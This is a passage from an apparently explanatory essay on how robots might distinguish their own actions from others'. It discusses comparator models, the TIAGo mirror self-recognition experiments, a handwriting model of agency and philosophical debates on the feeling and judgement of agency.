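Now a second robot of the same model starts work beside the first, and the share of outside sounds that match rises to 60%:

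P(self | match) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

The comparator's output is the same in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence for the conclusion in the second. The meaning of a match depends on facts about the surroundings that are not available to the comparator.

A programmer could add this calculation in a few lines and call one of the variables "self", but the designer would again have supplied the label. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues therefore set three requirements and leave others open. The robot needs a model of its environment and of itself, so that "self" refers to something. It has to convert the match and the observed change into a form it can reason with, such as "the door moved just after I pulled the handle" instead of a residual of 0.02. It must also reason about causes, for instance whether the door would have moved anyway. They add that nobody has yet made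 causal learning computationally manageable.

They also suggest how to look for causal understanding in infants, who cannot describe it. In a well-known experiment, a ribbon connects a baby's limb to an overhead mobile. Babies soon move that limb more often, which many researchers took as a sign that the babies had learned what moves the mobile. However, computer simulations by Zaadnoordijk and other colleagues produced the same increase with a simpler mechanism.

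Infants' reactions are more informative when the ribbon no longer moves the mobile. In a study of infants aged 3 to 4.5 months, the group whose brain activity showed a violated expectation also moved more for a while, then less. The researchers interpret the extra movement as an attempt to resolve the failed prediction. Ideally, infants would also show surprise when the mobile moves without their doing anything, but Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suspect that this is too difficult at that age.

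### Whether use can supply the content

The argument assumes that a system must derive a separate representation, "I caused this", from the match. Defenders of the comparator theory make a similar assumption. According to *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* (2014), standard explanations treat the sense of agency as one more representation in a causal chain.

But perhaps no additional representation is necessary. On a familiar view in the philosophy of mind, what a signal represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. For example, a robot that listens for voices while it works might look for the source of a noise only when the noise does not match its prediction, and keep working as it looks. If a noise matches and masks a voice, the robot would stop its arm.

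This robot's program does not contain cause(a, e). But stopping the arm helps only if the arm is making the noise, and looking around makes sense only if something else is making it. Suppose the engineers, or a learning process, kept the connections from a match to stopping and from a mismatch to looking around because they work in those situations. Then "I caused this" describes what the match represents better than "these two signals are equal" does.

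The ownership predicate could be implicit in the same way. If a robot's forward model receives only the robot's own commands, the program does not have to mark them as its own, because there are no others to confuse them with. Similarly, when people feel hungry, they do not need to work out whose stomach is empty.

This reply is demanding, because the use has to depend on who caused the input. If a noise canceller's output goes only to a speech recogniser, its purpose is to deliver clean speech, and removing a predictable hum from a ventilation system would serve that purpose as well as removing motor noise. At most, its prediction represents "noise to remove". Adding a comparator would change nothing unless another component used the result. Even then, if the recogniser used it to ignore badly cleaned frequency bands, the match would represent the quality of the sound rather than who caused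 it.

The robot would need to use the canceller for something more, such as deciding whether to stop the arm, and would need some way to discover the canceller's mistakes. If the arm stops and the noise continues, the robot should no longer treat that noise as its own.

| System | Response to a good match | Would the response also suit a predictable signal from another source? |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMO's noise templates | None; the program subtracts the template regardless | Yes |
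| Humanoid of 2016 | Removes more of the noise | Yes |
| Echo canceller | Keeps learning and suppresses the faint remainder | Yes, since the caller does not want to hear a second phone's echo either |
| ARMAR-III | Its reflexes stay inactive | Yes, if another program is already correcting the image motion |
| The imagined robot | Stops its arm in order to hear | No |

Critics could object that factories also use a sorting machine's output, since they send nuts and bolts to different packing lines, and ask whether the machine therefore represents nuts. A supporter of the reply can accept this in a limited sense, because a bolt in the wrong bin is a mistake. Mandler's point was about concepts available for thought and reflection, and a minimal sense of agency does not include reflection.

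The disagreement is therefore about how flexible the causal content has to be. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues require content that the robot can reason with, whereas under the reply from use, content tied to a few kinds of behaviour is enough. The lower standard seems sufficient for a sense of agency described as minimal. Their own test for infants gives it some support, since they treat extra movement as evidence of a causal model. However, no real system in the table meets even the lower standard.

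### A robot in front of a mirror

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) cite the objection by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues and go beyond a single comparison. They used TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera in its head. Its program tests whether the robot is generating the movement it sees, without using the robot's appearance.

The program performs two checks. A classifier receives the joint velocities that the program orders and the directions of movement in the image, and estimates whether the movement is *contingent*, meaning that it fits the robot's action. A forward model then predicts from the estimated joint angles where the hand should appear. Each new image adds to the evidence that the robot is seeing itself:

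evidence = −½ × (error / expected error)² + ln p(contingent) + constant

The error is the distance between the predicted and observed positions of the hand, and p(contingent) is the classifier's estimate. An error equal to the expected error contributes −0.5, while one four times as large contributes −8, which makes the larger error about 1,800 times less probable under the model. A contingency of 0.9 contributes −0.1, and one of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so the robot needs good results from both checks. Lanillos and colleagues call this a "double comparator".

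When the robot first faces the mirror, it has no model of its reflection, so the prediction error is large. It waves its hand from left to right with random pauses and trains the forward model on movements that the classifier considers contingent. Training ends after 200 examples or 20 seconds. If the model then predicts the hand well, the evidence builds up until the robot identifies the reflection as itself.

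The team placed TIAGo in 10 random positions in front of the mirror and ran 10 trials in each. It recognised itself every time. They then replaced the mirror with a similar robot that made the same movements with different random pauses. TIAGo could not learn to predict the other robot's hand movements and never mistook that robot for itself. It also distinguished itself from a person who tried to copy its movements, because the person's movements were slightly delayed.

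The contingency check brings the robot closer to cause(a, e) than a match alone does. The classifier's training examples included moments when the robot did not move, so it could learn something about the difference that moving makes. But Lanillos and colleagues assume that, before the robot faces the mirror, it has already learned how the image changes when it waves a hand in front of itself.

The program also does not calculate how well another agent would explain the movement. It rescales the evidence to a value between fixed limits and uses the result as the probability of "self". It would therefore classify a robot that moved in perfect synchrony with TIAGo as "self", as the team acknowledges. They point out that people would also feel agency over an arm that always moved as they commanded. A robot with better causal reasoning could test the other arm by making an unexpected movement.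 TIAGo's random pauses provide such a test, but the researchers programmed them, and the robot does not choose when a test would be useful.

TIAGo would probably also fail to recognise its own arm if a visitor waved it in front of the mirror. The joint angles would still predict where the hand appears, but the velocities the robot commanded would not match the movement. The robot has the information to register "this is my arm, but I am not moving it", yet it combines both checks into a single value for "self". The experiments did not include this case.

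The reply from use does not much help the case for TIAGo either, because the program stops once it has recognised the robot, and nothing else depends on the result. The researchers did notice that the other agent's hand sometimes distorted TIAGo's estimate of its own arm position, and that the robot then began to imitate the movement, which they had not planned. This happens because the controller moves the arm to reduce the difference between the hand's expected and observed positions, even when the camera shows the other agent's hand.

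### A model that writes and reads digits

TIAGo's forward model predicts only its own hand. *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction* (Kahl and Kopp, 2018) assumes that people use one system both to produce actions and to recognise those of others, which makes ownership harder to leave implicit. The paper's simulated system learned handwritten digits from one person's recordings. It uses the same stored movements to write a digit and to recognise someone else's, so a match with a stored movement cannot show who is writing.

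They therefore add an *intention signal*, which marks the digit that the system is about to write. The system then checks whether the visible strokes have the intended shape and timing:

likelihood = shape match × exp[−(timing error)² / (2π²)]

The setting π determines how much deviation in timing the system tolerates. Suppose the shape match is 0.9, but a stroke appears 0.2 seconds late and π is 0.1. The likelihood falls to 0.9 × exp(−2), or about 0.12. The agency estimate then changes gradually:

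new estimate = old estimate + K × (likelihood − old estimate)

If the estimate was 0.8 and K is 0.5, one late stroke lowers it to 0.46. K is larger when the system's predictions have been failing, so the estimate adapts faster when something unexpected happens.

In one simulation, the system wrote a 9 and saw its own strokes. The estimate rose quickly and levelled off after an irregularity in the simulated pen's movement. In another, the system wrote a 1 while the visual input showed a 3. The estimate rose at first, probably because the two digits begin similarly, but stayed at about 0.2. Kahl and Kopp ran the simulations without random variation, so they cannot report how often the system would be wrong.

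The intention signal gives the model a simple version of mine(a), and the estimate takes into account whether the visible result follows from an intended action. But Kahl and Kopp choose the intention for the system, which does not use the estimate to decide what to do next. They also did not test the most difficult case, another writer who produces the intended digit at the intended speed, where the formulas suggest that the estimate would be high. They acknowledge that the result might be criticised as little more than "a kind of tagging", but expect it to become more useful once they connect it to a model of what other people believe and intend.

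### Feeling and judgement of agency

The causal content might belong only to judgements about agency, in which case a match could be enough for a simpler feeling of agency. In 2008, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen distinguished the *feeling of agency*, a basic, non-conceptual sense of being the agent, from the *judgement of agency*, a conclusion reached afterwards. Someone may feel in control while typing, then judge from a misspelt word on the screen that a colleague must have edited the document.

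Those who proposed this division argue that a comparator cannot fully explain either the feeling or the judgement, so the division does not rescue the comparator theory. People sometimes attribute actions to themselves despite a mismatch. A match may also be unnecessary. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) illustrates this with an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When participants heard an instruction before each movement, they felt a high degree of agency over those hands, although they had sent no motor command from which a forward model could have made a detailed prediction.

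Synofzik and colleagues propose instead that the brain weighs several cues, and that the comparison is only one of them. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) replies that the comparator theory can explain more of their cases than they allow, and that their theory is too vague to explain why some patients believe that others put thoughts into their heads. The philosopher Glenn Carruthers had also defended a version of the comparator model, but later noted that researchers were growing uneasy with it.

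Zaadnoordijk and colleagues go further than Synofzik and colleagues. They apply their objection even to ordinary cases in which a match precedes a feeling of agency, because they think adults always add an inference. If the feeling is non-conceptual, though, it may not contain cause(a, e) in the explicit form their argument requires. They need to show that the feeling has this content before they can conclude that a match cannot produce it.

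Others question whether the comparison produces any distinctive feeling. *The feeling of agency hypothesis* examines the alternative that comparators control movement largely without consciousness. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, published in 2025, describes recent versions of the comparator theory that identify the sense of agency with awareness of the prediction itself. On this view, if you reach for a cup and your arm does not move as you intended, you lack a sense of agency because you were aware of a prediction that failed. However, a prediction of the hand's position does not specify what moves it there, and awareness gives engineers nothing to test in a robot.

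A robot that judges its own agency might also need to estimate how reliable its comparison is. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (Constant, Salomon and Filevich, 2022) tested whether people do this. Participants moved a hidden finger while a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement, either immediately or up to 200 milliseconds late. The scene was either bright or dim, which made the delay harder to see. After each movement, participants rated their agency from 1 to 6. In a separate task, they chose which of two movements they had controlled more and rated their confidence in that choice.

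The longest delay lowered the agency rating by about 2 points in bright light and 1.2 in dim light. Participants may have recognised that their perception was unreliable in dim light and given more cautious ratings. Or they may have judged dim scenes only against other dim scenes, without estimating their own uncertainty. Constant and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of each explanation to the data. The model without an estimate of uncertainty fitted the agency ratings better for 38 of the 40 participants included in the comparison. For the confidence ratings, the model with the estimate fitted better for 24 participants and the model without it for 13.

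People can monitor how reliable their decisions about agency are, but apparently don't when they simply rate their agency. A robot would not have to monitor its own uncertainty to judge its agency as people do. The result does not answer Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, because the participants already understood what it means to control a hand.

### Layers of predictive models

Prescott and colleagues treat the self as a group of partly separate abilities, including ownership, agency and a sense of continuing through time, and do not expect any single mechanism to produce it. In their proposal, lower layers of a robot's control system would predict joint positions, touch and images. Higher layers would predict more abstract things, such as goals and memories, and eventually form a concept of the self.

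On this view, a comparator can contribute to agency without being sufficient for it. Prescott and colleagues also cite Jékely and colleagues' argument that reafference gives all bilaterian animals, including worms, insects and people, an elementary sense of self. This argument is similar to the reply from use. A worm that shrinks from a touch, but not from the pressure caused by its own crawling, treats the two differently without any concept of a cause.

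However, adding layers does not guarantee causal content. A higher layer could learn that a door usually moves when the robot pulls the handle, but not that the pull causes the movement. To learn the cause, the robot would have to compare pulling with doing nothing, as with the door in the Ego-Foresight tests, and a much simpler system could make the same comparison.

Prescott and colleagues discuss a robot by Yamashita and Tani whose network had one layer for sensations and movements and another for intentions. When the researchers slightly disturbed the processing of prediction errors between the layers, errors remained inside the network, which Prescott and colleagues compare to abnormal feelings or thoughts. Stronger disturbances made the robot's movements disorganised or repetitive. Prediction errors therefore influenced what this robot did, unlike the errors in the NAO experiment. But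 this does not show that the robot could distinguish its own actions from somebody else's.

Prescott and colleagues also include values among the foundations of agency, meaning that some outcomes have to be better than others for the robot. This matters for the reply from use, because a robot has no reason to respond differently to its own noise unless the difference affects something it is trying to achieve. Engineers can supply such goals or let the robot learn them from rewards. Some critics, including Sharkey and Ziemke, set a higher standard, arguing that animals differ from existing robots because an animal constantly maintains its own body and acts in ways that help keep it alive. Prescott and colleagues accept that adding simulated needs to a control program would probably not satisfy these critics unless the robot could actually maintain itself.
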